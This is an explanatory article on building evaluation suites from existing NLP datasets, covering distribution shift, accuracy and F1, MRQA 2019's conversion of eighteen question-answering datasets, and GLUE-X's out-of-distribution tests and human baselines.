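# Combining existing NLP datasets into one suite to test generalisation to new text

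## What these suites are and how to read their scores

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds programs to handle human language. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative. Developers train a classifier by adjusting a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a collection of example texts. The texts and their labels together form a dataset (or corpus). A suite is several datasets, usually made by different teams, that researchers convert to a common format and report together. Researchers can use a suite to test how well a model performs on text from sources it was not trained on.

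Suppose a company trains a classifier on product reviews and then uses it on tweets. People write differently in tweets. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* that tweets tend to convey opinions through emotion more than film reviews do. The company wants an error rate for its tweets, but nobody has labelled any. Its existing score comes from a test set of product reviews held back from training. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness Gym* that such a score overestimates performance when conditions differ from those in the training data.

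A dataset of tweets that someone else labelled can stand in for the missing one. The obvious reason to borrow is cost. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, called it impractical to label data for every domain of interest. Borrowing also brings variety that one team would struggle to produce, and it lets two laboratories compare scores on identical examples. There are many datasets to borrow, and Goel and colleagues list fourteen evaluation sets for a single task, inference between sentences. But each dataset has its own annotation guideline (the written rules people followed to label it) and its own label scheme (the set of labels and what each one covers).

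Most models in this field learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, a model behind many of the older results, was pretrained to guess hidden words from the words on both sides, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models*. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. Test data is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as those examples and follows the same labelling rules. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or follows different rules. The generalisation gap is the ID score minus the OOD score. This gap is hard to interpret because it can reflect a change in source, a change in labelling rules, or both.

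### The tasks

Sentiment analysis means classifying a writer's attitude towards something as positive or negative. Some datasets use only those two labels, while others add "neutral" or use a scale of one to five stars.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model classifies whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). If a family is enjoying ocean waves at their feet, it follows that a family is at the beach. If a man is posing in front of an advertisement, the advertisement may or may not be for beer, so the label is neutral.

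Entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, organisation and place. The model has to get the boundaries right as well as the type. For example, it should label "Bank of England" as one organisation, even though the phrase contains the name of a country.

In extractive question answering, the model is given a question and a passage and must answer with a span of words copied from the passage. Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie", "the physicist" and a later "she".

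A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being part of the task. A well-known example comes from toxicity detection, the task of separating abusive comments from acceptable ones. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, cite classifiers that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" occurs often in toxic comments.

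### What can change between two datasets

Write x for a text and y for its label. The probability of drawing a particular text with a particular label then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes which texts turn up and how often. P(y|x) describes which label a text receives, given the text.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of texts, P(x), that leaves the distribution of labels for a given text, P(y|x), unchanged. For example, tweets might replace reviews, but an angry complaint would still get the same label.

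A change in label frequencies is easier to see when the joint distribution is factored the other way round, as P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y). P(y) changes while P(x|y), the distribution of texts within each label, stays the same. For example, after a faulty delivery, complaints might rise from a tenth of a shop's reviews to half, with the same wording as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector used in January, when pneumonia is far more common than in the training data but causes the same symptoms.

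A change in what a label means alters P(y|x), because the same text can then get a different label. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A definition mismatch occurs when two datasets use the same label name for different things.

"Label shift" usually means a change in label frequencies, as Lipton and colleagues use it, but Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in P(y|x), which others call concept shift.

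The two are also easy to confuse in the data. Suppose the word "refund" occurs in 40% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones. If half of all reviews are negative, a review containing "refund" is negative with probability 0.80. If only a tenth are negative, the probability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31. The link between the word and the label is much weaker, even though the labelling rules haven't changed.

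For a model f, expected accuracy on a test set is the sum, over all texts x, of P(x) × P(y = f(x)|x), with both probabilities taken from the test data. A score can therefore fall because the test set has more texts that are hard for the model, or because answers that used to be right now count as wrong. If two annotation guidelines disagree on a tenth of all texts, a model that has learned the first perfectly will score 90% under the second, even on texts it has already seen. It would be odd to call the missing ten points a failure to generalise. Hupkes and colleagues similarly argue that if an example has contradictory labels in the training and test data, it is unclear what good generalisation would be.

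### Accuracy, F1 and chance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. It can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain pie company. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100 tweets.

Researchers therefore also report precision (P), the share of flagged texts that the model was right to flag, and recall (R), the share of texts it should have flagged that it did flag. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

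Suppose a toxicity detector catches half of all toxic comments and wrongly flags 4% of civil ones. Set A holds 100 toxic and 900 civil comments. The detector flags 50 of the toxic comments and 36 of the civil ones, so precision is 50/86, recall is 50/100 and F1 for the toxic label is 0.54. Set B holds 500 of each kind, and the detector's two rates stay the same.

| | Set A (10% toxic) | Set B (50% toxic) |
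|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.4% | 73.0% |
| F1, toxic label | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Macro F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of always answering "civil" | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Macro F1 of always answering "civil" | 0.47 | 0.33 |

A change in label frequencies alone lowers accuracy by 18 points, raises F1 for the toxic label by 11, and slightly lowers macro F1. It also changes the chance level, which is the score of a method that ignores the text. With k labels, guessing uniformly at random gets 1/k of the answers right on average, but always choosing the most common label can do much better. The detector beats that second baseline by 1.4 points on set A and 23 points on set B.

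### Three designs

The simplest design is to train a model on one dataset and test it on several. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, did this with six models and three NLI datasets. SNLI takes its first sentences from image captions, MultiNLI covers ten genres of speech and writing, and SICK is a smaller set generated automatically from captions and video descriptions. BERT was the best of the six models overall, with the following accuracies (in per cent).

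| BERT fine-tuned on | Test: SNLI | Test: MultiNLI | Test: SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
| Both | 90.6 | not tested | 59.1 |

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure the gap along a row of the table, which compares a model's scores on two different test sets. By this measure, BERT loses 14.9 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, but only 3.6 in the other direction. This asymmetry is weaker evidence for training on the more varied MultiNLI than it looks, because SNLI seems to be the easier test set. Comparing scores down a column keeps the test set fixed. Training on the other dataset then lowers BERT's score by 8.5 points on MultiNLI and 10.0 on SNLI, so most of the asymmetry disappears.

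The SICK column is harder to explain by new text, because SICK and SNLI both draw on image captions, yet BERT's score falls furthest between them. Part of the reason is probably that the two datasets define contradiction differently. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that SICK's definition is narrower and more strictly logical. SNLI treats a man with a tattoo and a man with no tattoos who is getting a massage as a contradiction, although logically these could be two different men. SICK's machine-made sentences also differ in form, and well over half its pairs are neutral, so answering "neutral" every time would do about as well as BERT trained on SNLI. This experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

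The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 24.9 points over all models and pairings, depends heavily on which datasets are paired. Three of the five OOD pairings test on SICK, and their average drop is about 30 points, compared with about 17 for the other two.

In a second design, researchers train a model on a pool of datasets and test it on others they held out, to see whether varied training data helps with new data. The bottom row of the table is a small example: adding MultiNLI to SNLI for training raised BERT's score on SICK by 2.2 points. These results depend on which datasets the researchers chose to include in the pool and which they left out.

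Leave-one-dataset-out removes most of that choice. Researchers train on all datasets but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every dataset. The procedure resembles cross-validation, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as cutting one dataset into equal parts and testing on each in turn, except that each part is a whole dataset with its own texts and guideline. Ten datasets therefore require ten training runs and produce ten OOD scores. A held-out dataset can still be similar to the training data. For example, if the training data includes SNLI, SICK adds few new subjects.

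### From cross-dataset tests to a taxonomy

Researchers tested classifiers across text sources long before today's models. In 2007, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira trained sentiment classifiers on reviews of one type of product and applied them to reviews of another, though their aim was adaptation, which means fitting a classifier to a new domain. The suites discussed here mostly measure how well models perform without that fitting.

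*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an influential early suite of that kind, built from seven datasets. Models train on either SST-2, which contains short film reviews by experts, or IMDb, which contains long ones by amateurs, and are tested on the other. Each of the other five datasets supplies both the training and test data. Yelp reviews are split by type of restaurant, Amazon reviews by product category, a reading-comprehension set by newspaper (CNN or Daily Mail), a sentence-similarity set by source, and MultiNLI by genre.

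They tested thirteen models, from simple word counts to BERT and its successor RoBERTa. The pretrained models generally had smaller gaps. On sentence similarity, an LSTM, an older type of network, lost over 35% when the test moved to another source of captions, while RoBERTa gained slightly. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI's telephone conversations, BERT scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On the film reviews, models with similar scores on IMDb scored differently on SST-2, which testing on IMDb alone would not have shown. Larger versions of the same model did not have smaller gaps. RoBERTa, with more pretraining data, did better than BERT, but the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the older GloVe word representations came from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT from about 3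 billion.

The models in these studies are now out of date, but the results are still useful for building suites. BERT's accuracy hardly changed between genres within MultiNLI, where one project wrote the instructions for every genre. It fell by 8.5 to 10 points between MultiNLI and SNLI, whose instructions were nearly the same, and by far more on SICK. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained models were "moderately robust", and their choice of splits must have contributed to that result. Three years later, Li and colleagues still listed the shift from MultiNLI to SNLI among those that large pretrained models handled badly.

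Other suites made other choices. MRQA had put eighteen question-answering datasets into one format in 2019; GLUE-X later gathered OOD test sets for eight tasks, and the makers of BOSS selected datasets by dissimilarity and difficulty. To bring order to such work, Hupkes and colleagues proposed a taxonomy with five axes:

- the motivation of a study (practical, cognitive, fairness, or whether the model has really learned the task);
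- the type of generalisation, for instance to new domains, languages or tasks;
- the type of shift, in terms of P(x) and P(y|x);
- the source of the shift, from naturally different corpora to fully generated data;
- the locus, meaning the stages between which the data changes (pretraining, fine-tuning or testing).

*A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), the journal version, covers more than 700 experiments. An earlier version sorted 619 experiments from 449 papers this way, and almost half the studies in it relied on naturally occurring shifts, the category to which most reused datasets belong. In such studies the experimenter controls neither the data nor how it is divided, so texts, label frequencies and labelling guidelines can all change at once.

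Hupkes and colleagues classified the vast majority of studies as covariate shift, meaning that the texts were new but the labelling was unchanged. This count may include some studies where the labelling changed too. They acknowledge in a footnote that a change of domain can also change the labels, and that they counted such cases as covariate shift unless a paper specified otherwise. A growing share of studies fell under "assumed shift", where nobody had checked how the test data related to the training data. They suspect that the main cause is the use of very large and often private pretraining corpora.

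## MRQA 2019: eighteen question-answering datasets in one format

Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) 2019 was a competition for programs that answer questions about a passage. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, organisers Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) describe how they converted 18 English datasets to extractive question answering and kept 12 of them for testing. The passages ranged from Wikipedia and news to film plots, school exams and lecture transcripts. Some question writers could see the passage, but others, such as people searching Google, asked their questions before anyone had found one.

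### Converting the datasets

The organisers started from the format of SQuAD, in which crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions whose answers are spans of the paragraph. Spans are easier to score than free-form answers. Converting multiple-choice questions into span questions is also easier than the reverse, which requires inventing plausible wrong options.

The format required a single passage of limited length for each question. Where a dataset supplied several documents, the organisers joined them, with markers for titles and breaks, and kept the first 800 tokens. They dropped questions whose answer came after that point, which removed 1.1% of SQuAD's examples. They shortened other passages much more. Natural Questions pairs Google queries with whole Wikipedia pages, but MRQA supplies only the part of the page that annotators had marked as containing the answer. HotpotQA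 questions require combining two paragraphs, and the organisers removed the irrelevant paragraphs that had been included to make those two harder to find.

Every question also needed an answer in the passage. The organisers therefore removed questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable. DROP tests reasoning with quantities, and they removed every question in it whose answer was a number that did not appear in the passage. They also removed TextbookQA questions that were true-or-false or came with a diagram.

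For multiple-choice questions, the MRQA organisers kept the correct option if it appeared in the passage and deleted the others. They filtered out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those starting "which of the following", and checked random examples by hand. Some ambiguity probably remained. For example, a story might say that Anna bought bread and a lamp, and an exam might ask what she bought, with "a lamp" as the only correct option. Without the options, "bread" is an equally good answer, but it scores zero.

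Many datasets gave the answer as a string but not its position in the passage, so the organisers marked every occurrence of the string. If the answer to "When did the Titanic sink?" was "1912", they also marked "1912" in a sentence about somebody born that year. Their baseline model trained on the first occurrence in each stretch of text, so it sometimes learned from the wrong sentence.

Scoring ignores location too. A prediction is an exact match if it equals an accepted answer once both are lowercased and stripped of punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision and recall over words. If the accepted answer is "the University of Paris" and a model returns "University of Paris in France", three of the five returned words are right, so precision is 0.6. Only the article is missing, and it doesn't count, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75.

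### What a converted question loses

One of the 18 datasets, RelationExtraction, began as a collection of facts about pairs of entities. An entry might link Alan Turing to King's College by the relation educated_at(x, y) and include the sentence "Turing studied mathematics at King's College." A template turns the relation into the question "Where was Turing educated at?", and the answer is "King's College".

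The source also contains negative examples, but MRQA keeps only the positive ones. In a negative example, the same question might come with the sentence "Turing worked at Bletchley Park during the war", and the right response is that the sentence doesn't contain the answer. A model that always returns the one institution in the sentence would get the first example right and never be tested on the negative one, so the converted dataset can't measure whether the model recognises the relation. The passages also average only 30 tokens, so there are few wrong spans to choose from.

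The other datasets lost different things. The remaining DROP questions still involve quantities, but a good score on them is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. The organisers wrote in their notes on the data (MRQA, 2019) that some datasets had become harder than the originals (RACE, a set of school exams, without its answer options) and others easier (Natural Questions, with its short passages). They advised against expecting the same range of scores as in earlier work. The suite is therefore a reasonable test of finding answers that are known to be in a short passage, but it preserves much less of its sources' value as tests of reasoning, searching or knowing when to abstain. Fisch and colleagues report the share of discarded questions only for SQuAD, so it is hard to tell how much of the other sources survived.

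### Format conversion as a general method

Researchers converted datasets into other tasks before MRQA. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) turned existing annotations into textual entailment problems (now usually called NLI). The annotations recorded who did what to whom, what a pronoun refers to, or whether two sentences are paraphrases. The method automatically generates one or more hypotheses from a sentence and its annotation. For example, if "Anna thanked Maria because she had fixed the car" is annotated to show that "she" is Maria, the hypothesis "Maria had fixed the car" follows from the sentence, and "Anna had fixed the car" does not.

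In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (2018), Poliak, Haldar and colleagues used this approach, known as recasting, to turn 13 datasets covering seven semantic phenomena into more than half a million sentence pairs. Researchers can then test one NLI model on tasks that would otherwise need separate programs for pronouns, paraphrases and so on.

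MRQA's conversion mostly selects and trims questions that people wrote, so its main risk is that the remaining questions are unrepresentative. Recasting creates new sentences by rule, which carries other risks. If a template produces one label more often than another, a model can use the template's wording to guess the label. Even a model that doesn't do this may fail because the sentences are unnatural. With both kinds of conversion, the original label can be correct while the new task tests something else.

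### Known and hidden test datasets

The six training datasets were SQuAD, NewsQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and two sets of quiz questions, TriviaQA and SearchQA. Together they contain 516,819 questions. For another six datasets, teams received a development portion for checking their systems, and the organisers kept a separate test portion that shared no passages with it. The organisers hid the last six datasets, including their names, until the final test.

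A team that can score its system on a dataset will tend to keep whatever works there, including choices that help only by luck. It can also favour the training data that most resembles that dataset. Two teams that studied these resemblances found that training on the most similar dataset improved scores considerably. Hiding the test datasets prevents both kinds of tuning, but the text may still be familiar, since two of the hidden datasets used Wikipedia passages and a third used web snippets, like several of the training sets.

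Hiding datasets seems to have had little effect. The winning system beat the organisers' baseline by 11.5 points on the datasets with development data and by 10.0 on the hidden ones. Tuning on the development data may explain the difference, but the baseline also scored higher on the hidden datasets, which left less room to improve.

### Results

Ten teams entered. Baidu's D-Net won with an average F1 of 72.5 on the 12 held-out datasets, 10.7 points above the BERT-Large baseline's 61.8. The table gives the F1 of both systems on each dataset.

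| Test dataset | Passages | What the organisers left out | BERT-Large | D-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With development data* | | | | |
| RACE | School exams | Options, fill-in-the-blank questions | 41.4 | 53.5 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | Answers not in the passage | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| TextbookQA | School textbooks | Options, diagrams, true-or-false questions | 53.2 | 67.6 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | Unanswerable questions | 55.1 | 66.6 |
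| BioASQ | Biomedical abstracts | Abstracts without the exact answer | 66.6 | 75.3 |
| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia sentences | Sentences without an answer | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| *Hidden* | | | | |
| TREC | Wikipedia | Questions without a suitable retrieved passage | 53.6 | 66.8 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Web snippets | Questions with several answers | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| BioProcess | Biology textbook | Options | 63.6 | 75.6 |
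| QAMR | Wikipedia sentences | Invalid or redundant questions | 67.4 | 76.1 |
| MCTest | Children's stories | Options | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| QAST | Lecture transcripts | Most of each lecture | 80.8 | 88.8 |

D-Net's scores on RACE and RelationExtraction differ by 35.5 points, more than three times its average lead over the baseline. The type of question and the conversion to the shared format must matter a great deal, because unfamiliar text does not explain the order of the scores. Both systems did better on children's stories and lecture transcripts, which resemble nothing in the training data, than on TREC and DROP, whose passages come from Wikipedia. For QAST, the lecture dataset, the organisers kept only a section around the answer from roughly an hour of speech, so systems did not have to search most of the transcript. QAST has only 220 questions, but the final score is a plain average over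 datasets, so each QAST question counted about seven times as much as a DROP question.

D-Net combined XLNet and ERNIE 2.0, two pretrained models newer than BERT. Baidu's team also tried additional pretraining on science questions and search snippets, and training on NLI jointly with question answering, but left both out of the final system. The top three teams all used XLNet, and Fisch and colleagues attribute a significant gain to that choice of model alone. Systems that did well on the training datasets also did well on the held-out ones.

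Techniques aimed at new datasets helped less. A team from 42Maru and Samsung Research trained its model to learn features that don't depend on which dataset a question came from, hoping these would transfer to new datasets. This added 1.9 points to the smaller BERT baseline but only 0.4 to the larger one. Apple's team, which came second, improved its results by using fewer examples from TriviaQA and SearchQA and by adding training examples without an answer. Such examples are relevant even though every question in the suite has an answer, because most systems read long passages in pieces, and some pieces don't contain the answer.

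The organisers also tested how much a little data from the target datasets would help. They fine-tuned BERT-Large separately on each of the six public development sets, then tested it on the matching test set. Its average rose by 4.6 points, from 57.4 to about 62, still well below D-Net's 68.9. BERT-Large had scored 76.3 on the datasets it was trained on, 18.9 points above its original score on these six. A few hundred to three thousand labelled examples therefore closed about a quarter of that gap. The rest could reflect harder questions or too few examples, so the full 18.9 points should not be read as a failure to generalise. The extra training closed the distance to D-Net only on RelationExtraction, probably because that dataset covers a limited number of relations. The 4.6-point gain itself combines several effects, since the examples teach a model about the texts, the kinds of question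 and how long an answer should be.

### Later use

Researchers still use the MRQA 2019 collection, usually without its hidden part. The copy on Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing datasets, has a "test" split of 9,633 questions. This split consists of the six public development sets, which the loading script downloads from the organisers' development folder. A recent "MRQA test" score may therefore come from data that anyone can tune on. The BOSS suite also reuses MRQA files.

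*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) used the 12 public datasets to compare models that select a span with models that write an answer. On average, the span-selecting models did better on the held-out datasets. The input limit also affected the generalisation gap. The base version of T5, which writes its answers, scored 78.1 on the training datasets and 57.8 on the others when it could read 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same trained model scored 80.9 and 63.6. The gap shrank from about 20 points to 17 because the model could see more of the passage.

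Several 2026 papers, including *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* and *Beyond Position Bias*, use MRQA to test context compression, which shortens a passage into a compact internal form so that a language model can process it with less computation. In one of the most recent, *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (October 2026), Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. With full passages, it averaged 83.7 F1 on the six training datasets and 71.6 on the six public held-out ones. With passages compressed eightfold, the scores were 80.5 and 62.6. Compression therefore lowered F1 by 3 points on the training datasets and 9 on the held-out ones, a difference that an in-distribution test would have missed. The largest drop was 14 points, on RelationExtraction, which Serra Ortega and colleagues link to their type of compressor's difficulty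 with copying text word for word.

They also tested the model without any passage, a useful check for every suite of this kind. It still scored 13.5 on the training datasets and 18.0 on the held-out ones, with 31.5 on TextbookQA. Some questions, especially in the held-out datasets, can evidently be answered from general knowledge or by guessing. The full-passage score of 71.6 is only slightly above the 69.7 that D-Net reached in 2019 on the public part of the same six datasets. A larger version of Qwen3 reached 75.7, so higher scores were still possible. But without a human score on the converted questions, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors are the model's and how many come from ambiguous questions or overly strict answer strings.

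Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers choose different parts of the collection. In *COFFEQA* (October 2026), Kehelella and Dutta tested a way of training small models from a few examples. They used five of the training datasets and three of the held-out ones (DROP, DuoRC and RelationExtraction). D-Net's average would be 72.4 on the original test portions of those three, but it was 68.9 on all six datasets with development data.

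## GLUE-X: fifteen test sets for eight tasks

GLUE-X keeps its training datasets as they are and adds outside tests to each, whereas the MRQA organisers rebuilt 18 datasets as a single task. The training datasets come from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a 2018 suite of nine sentence-level tasks that gives each model one average score. The best average rose from 70.0 when GLUE launched to 83.9 by May 2019 (Nangia and Bowman, 2019, *Human vs. Muppet*). Models soon matched the estimated human score, but many of those results relied on shortcuts (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

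In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this performance carries over to text from other sources. They fine-tuned models on eight GLUE datasets and tested them, without further training, on outside datasets with the same labels. They left out the ninth GLUE dataset, WNLI, because it has too little data.

### Pairings and conversions

The table gives the pairings in the published version. It also gives the scores of ELECTRA-large, the best model tested, and of human annotators on the outside sets.

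| GLUE dataset | Task | Outside test sets | ELECTRA, ID | ELECTRA, OOD | People, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.3 | 94.7 | 92.4 |
| MultiNLI | Inference, three labels | MultiNLI's other genres, SNLI, SICK | 89.3 | 76.9 | 84.1 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | NewsQA | 93.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| RTE | Inference, two labels | SciTail, HANS | 88.5 | 78.7 | 86.5 |
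| MRPC | Paraphrases in news | QQP, Twitter | 92.6 | 70.0 | 79.3 |
| QQP | Duplicate questions | MRPC, Twitter | 89.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | SICK | 88.1 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | Grammar Test | 74.3 | 37.9 | 59.0 |
| Average | | | 89.2 | 74.6 | 80.1 |

Yang and colleagues count 15 outside sets. The table has 16 pairings but only 14 different datasets, because SICK and the Twitter set each appear twice. *Datasets for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, counts 16.

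Most datasets needed little conversion because their labels matched the task's. SICK's similarity ratings are decimals, so Yang and colleagues rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 4 to make five classes. Ratings of 1.6 and 2.4 therefore fall in the same class, while 2.4 and 2.6 fall in different ones. They also rearranged NewsQA's questions and articles into QNLI's format.

The Grammar Test is a bigger change. Yang and colleagues built it from fill-in-the-blank questions in high-school English exams. They labelled a sentence acceptable if it was completed with the right option and unacceptable if it was completed with a wrong one. But a wrong option can still make a grammatical sentence. If an exam asks for the missing word in "She was tired, ___ she went to bed", "but" makes the sentence odd, though still grammatical. A model that learned from CoLA to judge grammar could accept that sentence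 and be marked wrong.

### Results, and what changed them

The study covers 21 models, all now long superseded. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 of them, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, and prompted the other two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with a few examples. On average, the fine-tuned models scored 20.05% lower on out-of-distribution tests than on in-distribution ones. ELECTRA-large fell from 89.18 to 74.62, a relative drop of 16.3%.

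The loss is uneven. ELECTRA-large lost 2.6 points on sentiment and 36.5 on CoLA, and the CoLA loss accounts for almost a third of its average drop. A single dataset, SICK, also seems to explain most of the 12-point drop on MultiNLI. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), left SICK out of that pairing and sampled 3,000 examples from each remaining set. ELECTRA-large then scored 87.3, two points below its ID score. If the original figure weights the three outside sets equally, the model got about 56% on SICK. BERT got 55.0% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained it on MultiNLI and tested it on SICK, whose definition of contradiction is narrower. A much better model made almost no difference on SICK, which suggests that the low scores come more from the labels than from the text.

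An earlier version of GLUE-X allows a more direct check, because it reports results for the same models on different outside sets. It tested models trained on MRPC with QQP data, and the reverse. It also tested both on RTE and on HANS, a set built to catch models that rely on word overlap. RTE and HANS label entailment, not paraphrase. "Anna bought a red car" entails "Anna bought a car", but the two sentences don't mean the same thing. For the published version, Yang and colleagues replaced RTE and HANS with Twitter data in these paraphrase tests, and also changed the outside sets for models trained on RTE.

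ELECTRA-large's OOD score rose from 53.6 to 70.0 for MRPC and from 60.9 to 77.2 for QQP, and its overall average rose from 69.7 to 74.6. Human scores on the same two tasks fell by 5 and 7 points. The human lead over the best model shrank from 11.6 points to 5.5 only because the test sets changed.

Both versions of the paper describe ID and OOD scores as inversely correlated on MRPC, but this description does not fit the new outside sets. The correlation across the 19 models is about −0.1 with the old sets and about +0.6 with the new ones.

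### The human baseline

The introduction to GLUE-X gives a human out-of-distribution score of 81.3, the average from the earlier version. The published results table gives 80.14, with a footnote that the figures for RTE, MRPC and QQP are still being adjusted.

Annotators read instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, then labelled examples from the outside sets. This sensibly matches the models' situation, since neither people nor models see the outside guideline. But a person can understand a text perfectly and still give an answer that is marked wrong. Suppose an annotator has learned from MRPC's news sentences what counts as a paraphrase, and then sees the questions "How do I lose weight?" and "What is the fastest way to lose weight?" QQP comes from the question-and-answer site Quora, and *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) gives its purpose as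 reducing duplicate questions there. A site editor might merge the two questions, while the annotator might not call them paraphrases.

There is good evidence that QQP's labelling rules are hard to guess. Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on the original GLUE tasks and could not write concise instructions that matched QQP's labels. Their annotators' average of accuracy and F1 on QQP was about 70. GLUE-X's annotators scored higher, at 78.5, on the outside sets for the same task, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar text is the main obstacle. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the examples where all five annotators agreed, the human score on QQP rose by 12 points and BERT's by about 5. They took this to support the view that imprecise guidelines hold people back, while BERT can learn the conventions from 364,000 training examples.

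Some published labels are also doubtful. In 611 of SICK's pairs, the first sentence is labelled as contradicting the second but the second isn't labelled as contradicting the first, although contradiction works both ways. In *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Buis and colleagues had people annotate part of SICK again and found several problems in SICK's annotation guidelines. On the sentiment sets, people scored 2.3 points below ELECTRA-large. Most of the labels in these sets come from reviewers' star ratings, and a reader can't always tell from a lukewarm review whether its rating counted as positive or negative.

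The reported drop in human performance, from 87.1 to 80.1, also compares scores from different annotators, voting methods and sets of tasks. The 87.1 comes from Nangia and Bowman, who took a majority vote of five people per example. GLUE-X used two annotators for every dataset except SICK, which had ten. The 87.1 also includes WNLI, which is not in GLUE-X and on which people scored 95.9. Averaging only the eight tasks in GLUE-X gives 85.9, which reduces the drop from 7.0 points to 5.8, without adjusting for the difference in voting. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) questions the human baselines of SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, which also combine figures from separate studies.

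The human score is therefore a poor estimate of the best possible score. It more closely estimates how well someone can reproduce one dataset's labels after learning a related dataset's rules from a few examples.

### Reducing a suite to one number

A single number makes models easy to rank, but the ranking depends on how one calculates it. Consider three invented models.

| Model | ID | OOD | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
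|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 15 points | 16.7% |
| B | 80 | 70 | 10 points | 12.5% |
| C | 60 | 49 | 11 points | 18.3% |

A has the best OOD score, but B has a smaller drop than A in both absolute and relative terms. C's drop is smaller than A's in absolute terms but larger in relative terms. A program that guesses at random would have no drop.

This happens with the real models too. T5-small scored below ELECTRA-base both in distribution (80.4 against 85.9) and out of distribution (65.4 against 67.8). But its relative drop was smaller, so it ranks fifth of the 19 models on that measure and ELECTRA-base ranks fifteenth. GPT-3.5 lost 11.5 points, fewer than ELECTRA-large, yet its OOD score was nearly 8 points lower. GPT-3.5 was given only one example per label, so it learned less of each GLUE dataset's conventions and its score fell less when they changed.

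Someone choosing a model for new text should look at the OOD score, because it reflects the errors users will encounter. The drop from ID to OOD is more useful for judging how misleading an ID score is. When used to measure robustness, the drop favours weak models, so some later studies adjust OOD scores for ID performance.

GLUE-X averages scores over the eight tasks, while the 2023 follow-up averages over 15 dataset pairings. The follow-up's average for ELECTRA-large is 79.9, but averaging the same results by task gives 75.7. Most of the difference comes from sentiment, the easiest task, which makes up four of the 15 pairings but only one of the eight tasks.

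GLUE-X also reports a Friedman rank, which is a model's average rank across the tasks:

average rank = (rank on task 1 + … + rank on task n) / n

A model's average rank does not reflect the size of its leads. ELECTRA-large leads T5-large by 1.8 points on average OOD score, but their average ranks are nearly equal, at 2.13 and 2.38. About four-fifths of ELECTRA-large's lead comes from CoLA, and on the other seven tasks it is ahead by 0.4 points on average.

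The drawback is that a model's average rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model P beats model Q on the first two of three tasks and loses on the third. P leads with an average rank of 1.33 to Q's 1.67. If two more models are added that rank below both on the first two tasks but between Q and P on the third, P's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2. Q stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, even though neither model's results have changed. *What are the best systems?* (2022) instead recommends a Kemeny consensus, the ordering that differs least from the separate task rankings. Here it would keep P first, because P beats every other model on two of the three tasks.

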